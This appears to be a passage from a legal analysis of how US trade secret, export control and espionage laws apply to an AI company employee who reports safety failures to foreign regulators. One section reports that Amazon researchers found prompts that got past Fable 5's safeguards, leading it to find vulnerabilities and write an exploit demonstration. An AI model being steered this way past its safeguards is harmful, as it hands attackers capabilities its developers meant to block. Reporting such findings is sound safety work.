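The immunity also covers a trade secret in a complaint or other document "filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding", if the filing is under seal. Congress did not specify an American proceeding, and this branch has no "solely" requirement. An employee suing in Dublin over her dismissal could therefore claim immunity for sealed papers, although *Small* would again be an obstacle. A tip to the AI Office is a harder case because no proceeding exists when she sends it, and the recipient's promise of confidentiality is different from a court-controlled seal.

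A separate provision lets a person who sues her employer for retaliation use the trade secret in the lawsuit if she files it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

Finally, the section does not excuse anything "otherwise prohibited by law", such as accessing material by unauthorized means. The immunity is for "the disclosure" of a secret, and unlike the Whistleblower Directive, the statute does not expressly mention how the person acquired it.

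### How courts have applied it

In the earliest well-known decision, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager, Timothy Loftus, who had carried boxes of documents and a laptop out of its offices. Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, saying he had given the documents to his lawyer to report unlawful claims practices. The judge refused. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defense, whose facts the employee must prove, and at that stage nobody had established what was in the documents or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. Loftus also had not filed a whistleblower claim. The judge ordered him to give up the documents.

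Later employees have won dismissal when the company's own allegations showed that they had shared the material only as the statute allows. In *Christian v. Lannett Co.* (2018), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's federal trade secret claim against a woman who was suing it for discrimination and had shared company documents with her lawyer. In *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), a consultant had given an energy company's documents to his lawyer and the SEC. A federal court in Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims against him before the parties exchanged evidence.

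These decisions suggest that the outcome depends mostly on who received the documents. An employee who sent them only to a lawyer and an American agency has a real chance of ending the case early, but she cannot do so if the company can truthfully allege that she also sent them to a regulator in Brussels. No reported decision appears to extend the immunity to a foreign authority.

### Can an attorney pass the material on?

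The researcher may give trade secrets to an attorney, and the attorney can safely receive them. If the attorney then forwards them to the AI Office, nothing in the section protects that disclosure.

An employee's disclosure to a lawyer is immune if she makes it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The section does not specify which authority must eventually receive the report, so she can argue that giving the lawyer documents is protected even if she hopes the matter will reach a regulator in Brussels.

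When the lawyer forwards the documents, that is a new disclosure and needs its own immunity. US law provides one for disclosures to American officials, but not to the AI Office. The researcher could share the liability, because people who agree on a plan to pass on a secret can be guilty of conspiracy, and a person who causes someone else to commit a federal crime is as guilty as if she had committed it herself. American lawyers may not knowingly help a client commit a crime, and attorney-client privilege does not cover advice sought in order to commit one. A careful lawyer would therefore refuse to forward the code or the full test report to the AI Office.

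An employee's confidential disclosure to a Belgian lawyer may well be immune, because the section refers to "an attorney" without requiring an American one. But if the lawyer then sends the AI Office a letter containing a trade secret, that disclosure is not immune.

A lawyer can read the whole test report under the immunity, work out which facts prove the breach, and send the AI Office a letter that contains only those facts and no trade secrets. This is probably the most valuable use of the attorney clause for someone who wants to report abroad.

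The researcher can also report to a federal or state official, whose agency may then share the information with the AI Office. Her own disclosure keeps its immunity if the agency does so. The trade secret chapter does not prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by American public bodies, but another federal statute makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. An agency might therefore need a formal agreement with the EU before sharing the information, and the researcher cannot force it to share anything.

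### Civil suits

Even if prosecutors bring no charges, the U.S. Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the disclosure. The company must show that the employee disclosed a trade secret without consent when she knew, or had reason to know, that she had a duty to keep it secret. It need not show that she intended to benefit or injure anyone, so she can lose a civil case over conduct that could not support a theft conviction.

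The court can order her to stop, and can award the company its actual losses, any unjust enrichment that those losses do not reflect, or a reasonable royalty. If she acted "willfully and maliciously", it can award additional damages of up to twice that amount and make her pay the company's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize her laptop before she can respond, with a hearing to follow within seven days.

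The company may struggle to prove that a confidential report caused it much loss. A regulator does not compete with it, and a judge is unlikely to make an employee reimburse a fine that the company incurred by breaking the law. Damages would be much larger if the material leaked. Even without large damages, the cost of defending the case would frighten most employees. The company could also sue for breach of contract.

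Two provisions help her. If the company brings its trade secret claim in bad faith, the court can make it pay her legal fees. And employers must tell employees, contractors and consultants about the immunity in any confidentiality agreement signed or updated since May 2016, or refer them there to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees under the federal Act from someone who never received this notice. The rule does not require the disclosure itself to have been immune, so it should help even a person who reported to Brussels. Her contract is worth checking for the notice first, since that takes a few minutes. A missing notice may not help her under state trade secret law, which has its own rules on damages.

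### Does it matter where she sends the report from?

The researcher cannot avoid these laws by handing over the documents in Brussels. Section 1837 applies the whole chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen (even one living abroad) or permanent resident, or if an act in furtherance of the offense took place in the United States.

US trade secret law covers a British employee of the same company in London, with no American citizenship or green card, only if part of the offense took place in the United States. Downloading the test report from a server in California might be enough. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago applied section 1837 to a civil suit between companies and held that marketing products at American trade shows was a sufficient act. A court that followed that decision might require little more than a download. If the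 employee worked entirely from files held in London, the American company would have to rely mainly on British law.

The prohibitions apply to many people outside the United States, but the only government officials they can safely report to are American. Proposals to amend the immunity are mostly meant to fix this mismatch.

### Items A to D under trade secret law

Item A, the statement that the company released the model without the risk evaluation, is probably not a trade secret. A trade secret must have economic value because other people do not know it, and since 2016 the relevant people have been those who could profit from its disclosure or use. Learning that a test never took place would not help a rival developer build a better model. The company might reply that an investor betting against its shares would pay for the news. But the news is valuable to him because it shows the company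 is in trouble, and most judges would be reluctant to protect that kind of value as they would an invention's. If item A is not a trade secret, sending it is neither trade secret theft nor economic espionage, and the company has no trade secret claim. It would still be safer for her to leave technical detail out of the statement, and a lawyer's opinion that it contains no trade secret would help rebut any suggestion that she believed it did.

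Item B, the internal test report, is the uncertain one. It probably contains trade secrets if it includes the company's methods, such as the prompts that made the model misbehave or the tools built to run the tests. Sending it to Brussels would then expose her to a civil suit, and to an espionage charge if a court accepted the broad reading of "benefit". A theft charge would probably fail because she had no economic motive. She could reduce the risk by removing the methods and sending only the list of tests and their dates, which shows that the evaluation is missing.

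Item C, the training methods and code, is trade secret material by any definition, and she would have a poor explanation for sending it because the office does not need it to prove the breach. The narrow reading of "benefit" would also no longer help her, because it depends on the recipient only enforcing the law, and the AI Office also has the job of promoting AI development in Europe. A prosecutor could use that role to argue that she knew the code would help a foreign government and, with more difficulty, that she meant it to have an economic use.

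Item D, the model's weights, raises the same problems with far more at stake. Few employees can copy a leading model's weights without bypassing a security control, and the immunity would not excuse the researcher for doing that even if she gave the weights to the FBI. The weights' value could also affect her sentence. In Zheng's case, the court based its calculation on about $1.06 million in profits that General Electric might have lost. The recommended range was 63 to 78 months, and the court sentenced him to 24. The researcher could argue that she intended no loss, but the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and her employer would raise that at sentencing.

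## When does a safety report count as an export?

A safety report counts as an export when it carries technology or software out of the United States, or to a foreign national inside the country. Most such exports to an allied country need no license, so export law is less restrictive than trade secret law for much of what the researcher in San Francisco might send to Brussels. But export rules can change suddenly. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from two of the company's models.

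An employer's permission does not make an unlicensed export legal. Export law protects American security and foreign policy, whereas trade secret law protects the company, which can waive that protection.

### What the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations apply to commercial goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

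Emailing a file from the United States to Brussels is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. U.S. export rules still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so an employee in London who forwards her American employer's training code to Brussels "reexports" it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that a deemed export is treated as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if the researcher handed her employer's training code to a Belgian official at the EU's San Francisco office, the law would treat it as an export to Belgium. U.S. citizens, green card holders and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons under the rule, but someone on a work visa is.

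A release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, so if a foreign colleague could have opened a folder but never did, its contents were not released to them.

"Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The regulations define development broadly, including prototype testing, so instructions for training or testing a model can qualify. The fact that a company skipped a test does not qualify, because it isn't necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain anything.

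The rules do not cover information that is available to the public without restriction, such as a published safety report or a model whose weights anyone can download. They also do not cover fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A company's confidential test report will usually qualify for neither exclusion.

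### When an item needs a license

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a type of item and gives the reasons for controlling it. A separate chart shows, for each reason, the countries to which exports require a license. An exporter therefore has to know what the item is and where it is going.

If an item falls under the regulations but matches no entry on the list, it is classified as "EAR99". Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license, but not to embargoed countries or certain users, such as Chinese military intelligence. Most of a general-purpose model's code and documentation is probably EAR99, because the list currently has no entry for such models.

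However, a safety file can contain listed technology about something other than the model. If a company tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the report may reprint the model's best answers. Those answers could include technology for producing certain pathogens, which can need a license even when it is sent to an ally. A cybersecurity test may contain controlled information about hacking tools, and a document about training may describe the design of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November the license requirement for advanced AI chips and related technology has covered China and other restricted countries, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Belgium and Britain are in neither group, so the chip rules would matter less to someone writing to Brussels.

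### The control on model weights

For a short time, one entry on the list did name AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule required a license to send a model's weights anywhere in the world if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS would presume that it should refuse the license. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

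Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. Many people mistakenly took this to mean that the control was gone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still law a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026. The rule that removed it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

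The gap matters to anyone who sent covered weights abroad during those eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned companies in May that the government has five years to bring a case. A criminal case would be hard to win because the government publicly told exporters it would not enforce the rule.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the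 White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the findings.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, after a day of tense calls with senior officials. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's law firm commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick required an individual license before any export or deemed export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

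The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, the company said the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also disputed the danger. Several less capable models it tested found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

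The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, a second letter removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the public version. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

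### Was the directive lawful?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific buyers in China. This one was far broader, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

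Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick cited. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

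Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. But the firm knows of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner on that basis, regardless of country or purpose. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the law requires before the department treats something as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

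A person who chats with Fable sees only its answers, so it is doubtful that she receives an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position BIS held for years, that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export so long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power.

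Commerce could reply that a determined user can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the regulations do not treat giving the machine-readable version of a program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though skilled people can reconstruct the source code from it.

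Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on its legality.

I find the objections persuasive for remote use of a model but much weaker for transfer of its weights. Someone who receives the weights can run the model herself, and even the Harvard essay accepts that access to them is probably a release of technology. The best argument against the directive would therefore do little to help a whistleblower who sent weights abroad.

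### What it would have meant for an insider

Suppose an American employee of Anthropic had wanted to tell Britain's AI Security Institute in mid-June that Fable's safeguards were failing. The directive covered the models but not statements about them, so a short written warning would not have needed a license. If she had given a tester in London a Fable login to demonstrate the failure, she would have made an unlicensed export under Commerce's theory. The Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the sentence quoted from the letter makes no exception for an allied government.

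A French colleague in the same office could have reported what she already knew. But if Commerce's theory was right, she could not lawfully have opened Fable to confirm it, and an American who showed her the weights would have made a deemed export to France.

The letter was addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, so an employee who acted alone could have argued that it did not bind her. I would not rely on that argument, because export law also punishes people who cause or assist a violation. A prosecutor could say that she had used her company access to make Anthropic export the model without a license.

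These letters are private. Anthropic announced its letter, but another company might not, and a lawyer who checks the public list would find nothing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration also finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August without publishing it. An employee may have to ask her company's export compliance staff whether a model is restricted, which could alert them to her plans.

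### Exceptions for governments, and none for whistleblowers

The export regulations contain no exception for whistleblowers. A license exception for safety reports has only been proposed, and bills that would reward tips about chip smuggling cover reports to American officials.

The closest existing exception is section 740.11(c), which lets exporters send many listed items to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use in their own territory. It isn't limited to companies, so a private employee could use it. But it refers to national governments. The AI Security Institute is part of a British ministry and should qualify, while the EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and probably does not. The exception also leaves out items that the United States controls because of chemical, biological, nuclear or missile risks, which are the parts of a dangerous-capability test most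 likely to need a license. Nor does it appear to override an order under section 744.22.

Another exception covers some technology that BIS controls only for national security reasons, but the recipient must first promise in writing not to pass it on to restricted countries. The AI Office could give that promise through its anonymous inbox, if its lawyers agreed.

The control list's cybersecurity entries limit the export of certain technology, but those limits do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or for coordinating the fix. This exception could protect an engineer who tells a foreign cybersecurity agency about a flaw in her company's software, but it would not obviously cover a report that a model is good at finding flaws in other people's software.

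The researcher could also apply to BIS for a license. Export law generally requires BIS to keep applications confidential, but she would have to tell the U.S. government that she plans to report to a foreign one, then wait for permission.

### Penalties

A person who "willfully" breaks the export rules commits a crime and faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Attempting or conspiring to commit a violation carries the same maximum penalties.

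An employee generally acts "willfully" if she knows her conduct is unlawful, even if she doesn't know which entry on the list covers the file. An employee who gets a lawyer's written opinion classifying a document as needing no license is therefore in a much stronger position than one who guesses. A prosecutor could use an employer's annual export training to help show that an employee knew the rules.

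Civil penalties do not require a guilty state of mind. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the Commerce Department could penalise an exporter who did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum per violation is $374,474 (Compute Law Blog's figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Twice the value of a leading model's weights could be very large, although it is unclear how a court would value a file given to a regulator for free. BIS can also ban a person from taking part in exports, which would make it hard for a company that handles controlled technology to employ her.

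### Military work

Weapons and technical data about them fall under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department administers ITAR and, with some exemptions, usually requires approval for every foreign destination, including allies. Willful violations carry the same criminal maximums of 20 years and $1 million. Civil penalties require no proof of intent and can exceed $1.2 million per violation. A general-purpose model does not fall under ITAR merely because soldiers use it, but data about adapting one to guide a missile probably does. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received four years in prison after letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project. The appeals court held in *United States v. Roth* (2011) that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not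 that he knew the data was on the munitions list. An AI employee whose project has a military customer should therefore find out whether ITAR applies before sending even a test summary abroad.

### Items A to D under export law

Item A, the statement that the company released the model without the risk evaluation, is almost certainly not a controlled export, because it contains no technology. This is true whether the researcher is an American citizen or a foreign national, and whether she writes to Brussels or London. It could become a controlled export if she added details such as working instructions for making the model help with a nerve agent.

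Item B, the internal test report, probably contains some technology, but most of it is likely to be EAR99 and can go to Belgium without a license. The main risk is the model's answers in tests of dangerous capabilities. If she sends only the list of tests and their dates, as she might already do to protect herself under trade secret law, she also removes almost all of the export risk.

Sending Item C, the training methods and code, to the AI Office would expose her to serious trade secret claims, but it would often need no export license because no list entry covers the training of general-purpose models. She would still have to check it for listed material, such as chip designs or some kinds of encryption. Sending the same code to a Chinese authority would be much riskier for her because of the restrictions on military and intelligence users there.

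Item D, the model's weights, is the hardest case. No public entry has named them since November 2026, so she could probably send them to Brussels without a license unless the government has restricted them in a letter she has never seen. The government treated weights as too dangerous to export in 2025, and in 2026 it placed a whole model under control in one evening. Not knowing about the letter would be a good defense to a criminal charge but not necessarily to a civil penalty. Such a letter is most likely to cover the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking or biology, which is also the kind of model most likely to alarm an employee.

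Sending a file to Brussels is an export to Belgium, whatever the researcher's nationality. But if she is a foreign national, her employer may have needed a license to show her the file at all, and if she takes a copy to her home country on a visit, she exports it there too. Under American immigration law, the government can also deport a noncitizen, even one with a green card, for activity that violates or evades the export laws, without first getting a criminal conviction.

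## When does national security law apply?

Most safety reports contain nothing that American national security law covers, because an AI company cannot classify its own work. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. An employee is at risk when she learns something from the government or makes something for it. If she then sends that information abroad, she could face life in prison, and her reasons would be almost no defense.

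### Who holds government secrets at an AI company?

Government secrets usually reach AI companies through contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, which The Intercept sued to obtain, showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all worked closely with the military. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for engineers with security clearances (official permission to see classified information) to help the government use the company's models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". These cleared employees are the people best placed to notice a dangerous failure in a military system, and they have promised the government secrecy.

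That promise lasts after the work ends. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic's cleared staff must still protect the classified information they learned from that work.

An employee without a clearance may also come across classified information, because the government now tests commercial models in secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, created a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may leave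 a company with limited insight into how the government tested its model (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the voluntary framework, though unpublished, is not. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An employee who has heard about a test in a meeting may not know whether what she heard is classified.

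The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government may also ask about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. A company's own results do not become classified merely because it shows them to an agency, though the agency's assessment of them can be classified.

### Nuclear information

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule, under which it is secret even if no official has marked it as classified. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the legal definition of this category, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

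An AI model could therefore produce a secret that nobody gave it, for example by working out a weapon design during a safety test. *Management of Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, softens the rule for information that people in the United States generate without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide that such information is Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. Another section of the Code requires a public notice of each such decision, but the notice need not reveal any details, so an employee could read it without knowing that it concerned her company's test.

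Companies that test models with the government cannot safely rely on this exception for private work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the agency kept some information classified but gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that caught 94.8% of weapons queries in a preliminary test. This arrangement also protects employees, because they cannot leak information the agency never showed them.

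### What do the offenses require?

The main offenses are in the Espionage Act of 1917 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. They differ mostly in who receives the information and what the sender must have known or intended.

| Offense | Information | Recipient | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793(d) and (e) | Relates to the national defense | Anyone not entitled to it | Willful | 10 years |
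| Espionage Act, section 794(a) | Relates to the national defense | A foreign government, its staff or its citizens | Intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| Espionage Act, section 798 | Classified, about codes or communications intelligence | Anyone unauthorized | Knowing and willful | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
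| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that it will be used for either purpose | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Restricted Data | Anyone unauthorized | Knows, or has reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | Fine of $12,500 |

Sections 793 (*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*) and 794 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code never mention classification, which did not exist in its modern form when they were enacted in 1917. Courts ask whether the government kept the information closely held and whether disclosing it could damage the United States or help another country. A classified marking is strong evidence of both. A company's private research would be hard to fit into this test because the government never held it.

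Section 793(d) applies to people who had the material lawfully, and 793(e) to people who did not. Under both, if the information is not in a document, prosecutors must also prove that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Courts generally do not require this for documents, so sending a classified report is easier to prosecute than describing it from memory. Both subsections also punish keeping material in some circumstances, so a cleared researcher who takes a classified report home as evidence for a later complaint may have broken the law before telling anyone.

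Section 794 is the most serious offense for someone reporting abroad. It would hardly help to argue that the EU's AI Office is not part of a foreign government, because section 794 also covers information sent to any "subject, or citizen" of a foreign country, and the officials who read the office's inbox are citizens of EU countries. It also does not matter that those countries are allies. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court wrote of the phrase about helping a foreign nation that "no distinction is made between friend or enemy".

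Section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is narrower. It covers codes, the equipment used to make or break them, and the interception of communications. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had reason to believe anyone would be harmed. The section could apply to disclosing a classified test of whether a model can break a government's encryption.

For nuclear secrets, the lesser offense under section 2274, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, is the more likely charge against someone who meant well. Section 2277, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, has no requirement concerning injury to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation. It covers current and former employees of federal contractors, including staff at AI companies with federal contracts.

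### Winner, Hale and Snowden

The best-known recent prosecutions were of people who gave secrets to journalists. All three leakers below worked for private contractors at the time, as cleared AI employees do.

Reality Winner was a translator for an NSA contractor in Georgia. In 2017 she mailed The Intercept a top secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. Prosecutors charged her with one count under section 793(e). Her lawyers wanted to show that the report's release could not have harmed the national defense, but the court refused most of the subpoenas they asked for. She pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months, at the time the longest federal sentence for a leak to the press.

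Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, was working for a contractor at a defense mapping agency when he gave a reporter documents about the American drone program. He believed the public did not know how often drone strikes killed people other than the target. Prosecutors charged him under sections 793 and 798 and with theft of government property. His lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred the Espionage Act charges. Prosecutors asked the judge to keep his motives from the jury. Hale pleaded guilty to one count under section 793(e) and was sentenced in 2021 to 45 months in prison. At sentencing, the judge told him he could have spoken out against the drone program without taking any documents.

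In 2013, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents, including evidence that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and with offenses under sections 793(d) and 798. He went to Russia and has never stood trial, though he has said he would return if a jury could hear why he did it. In 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized the phone records program, but the charges against him remained. An employee who exposes something illegal can evidently still commit a crime in doing so.

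Courts usually take "willfully" in the Espionage Act to mean that a person knew she was breaking the law, which can be true even if her motive was good. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a Navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a British military magazine, and rejected his argument that the Act applied only to spies. A good motive can still affect the sentence or persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case, but a defendant cannot compel a prosecutor to drop it.

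### Is a regulator safer than a newspaper?

A confidential report to an allied regulator would normally do less damage than a published article, because fewer people read it, hostile governments are less likely to see it, and the recipients may be used to handling secrets. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. But the decision to share secrets under that agreement belongs to governments, so even an EU official with the right clearance is not entitled to secrets that an employee sends.

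Under the law itself, disclosing national defense information to a foreign regulator is riskier than disclosing it to a journalist. Prosecutors charged Winner, Hale and Snowden under provisions with ten-year maximums. Section 794, which covers disclosures to foreign governments, was a poor fit because they had gone to journalists, but a person who writes to Brussels supplies the missing foreign recipient. For a first offender who discloses a document below top secret, the federal sentencing guidelines have recommended a starting range of roughly four to five years under section 793, but more than 17 years under section 794.

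Lawrence Franklin's case is the closest example of someone disclosing information to an ally because of policy concerns. Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who worried that American policy toward Iran was too soft, passed classified information to an Israeli diplomat and two pro-Israel lobbyists. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to keeping classified documents, and in 2006 a judge sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison. The judge later reduced this to ten months of confinement outside prison because Franklin had cooperated with prosecutors. His case differs from that of a researcher who tells a regulator about a breach of its rules, since Franklin was an official dealing with a diplomat. Still, he was prosecuted even though Israel is a US ally.

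### Can answering questions make her a foreign agent?

A person who holds no secrets can still break the laws on foreign agents. Section 951 of the U.S. Code, *Agents of foreign governments*, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. It defines an agent as someone who "agrees to operate" in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

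Sending one report does not amount to an agreement, but the AI Office can ask follow-up questions through its inbox, and the risk depends on what it asks. If it asks when the company released the model, and the researcher in San Francisco answers from memory, she is acting like any witness. An appeals court held in *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021) that a person must do more than act in parallel with a foreign government or share its goal to count as its agent. If the office asks her to search a colleague's files for the missing evaluation plan, and she agrees, a prosecutor could credibly argue that an official directed her. A standing arrangement, in which she reports every month on whatever the office wants to know, would be close to what the statute describes. Even if the material were harmless, that would not defeat the charge.

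A person can be guilty under section 951 without knowing that she had to notify anyone, as another appeals court held in *United States v. Campa* (2008). She could avoid the offense by notifying the Justice Department, but it would then know about her report. The section's exception for legal commercial transactions does not obviously help someone who is not buying or selling anything.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 applies only to people who act for a foreign principal and engage in certain activities in the United States. The definition in the U.S. Code (2017) includes anyone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, and a regulator's follow-up question is a request in the ordinary sense. But the activities covered are mainly trying to influence American policy or public opinion, handling money, and representing the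 foreign principal's interests to American officials. Answering a regulator privately is none of these. In *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), an appeals court also read "request" as closer to a command than to a general appeal. FARA would become a more serious concern if the AI Office asked an employee to lobby Congress on its behalf.

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under section 951 and FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Under that policy, an honest witness should not face such charges, but any attorney general can withdraw the policy.

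The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to correspond with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat US government measures. The US government has objected to European regulation of American technology companies, so a prosecutor could try to argue that reporting to an EU regulator violates the Act. But nobody has been convicted under it, and the last known indictment was in 1852.

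### Where can she take a classified concern?

The law provides channels for reporting concerns that involve classified information, all of them American. Section 793 prohibits disclosure to people "not entitled" to the information, so an employee may generally tell an official who has the right clearance, a need to know and a secure way to receive it.

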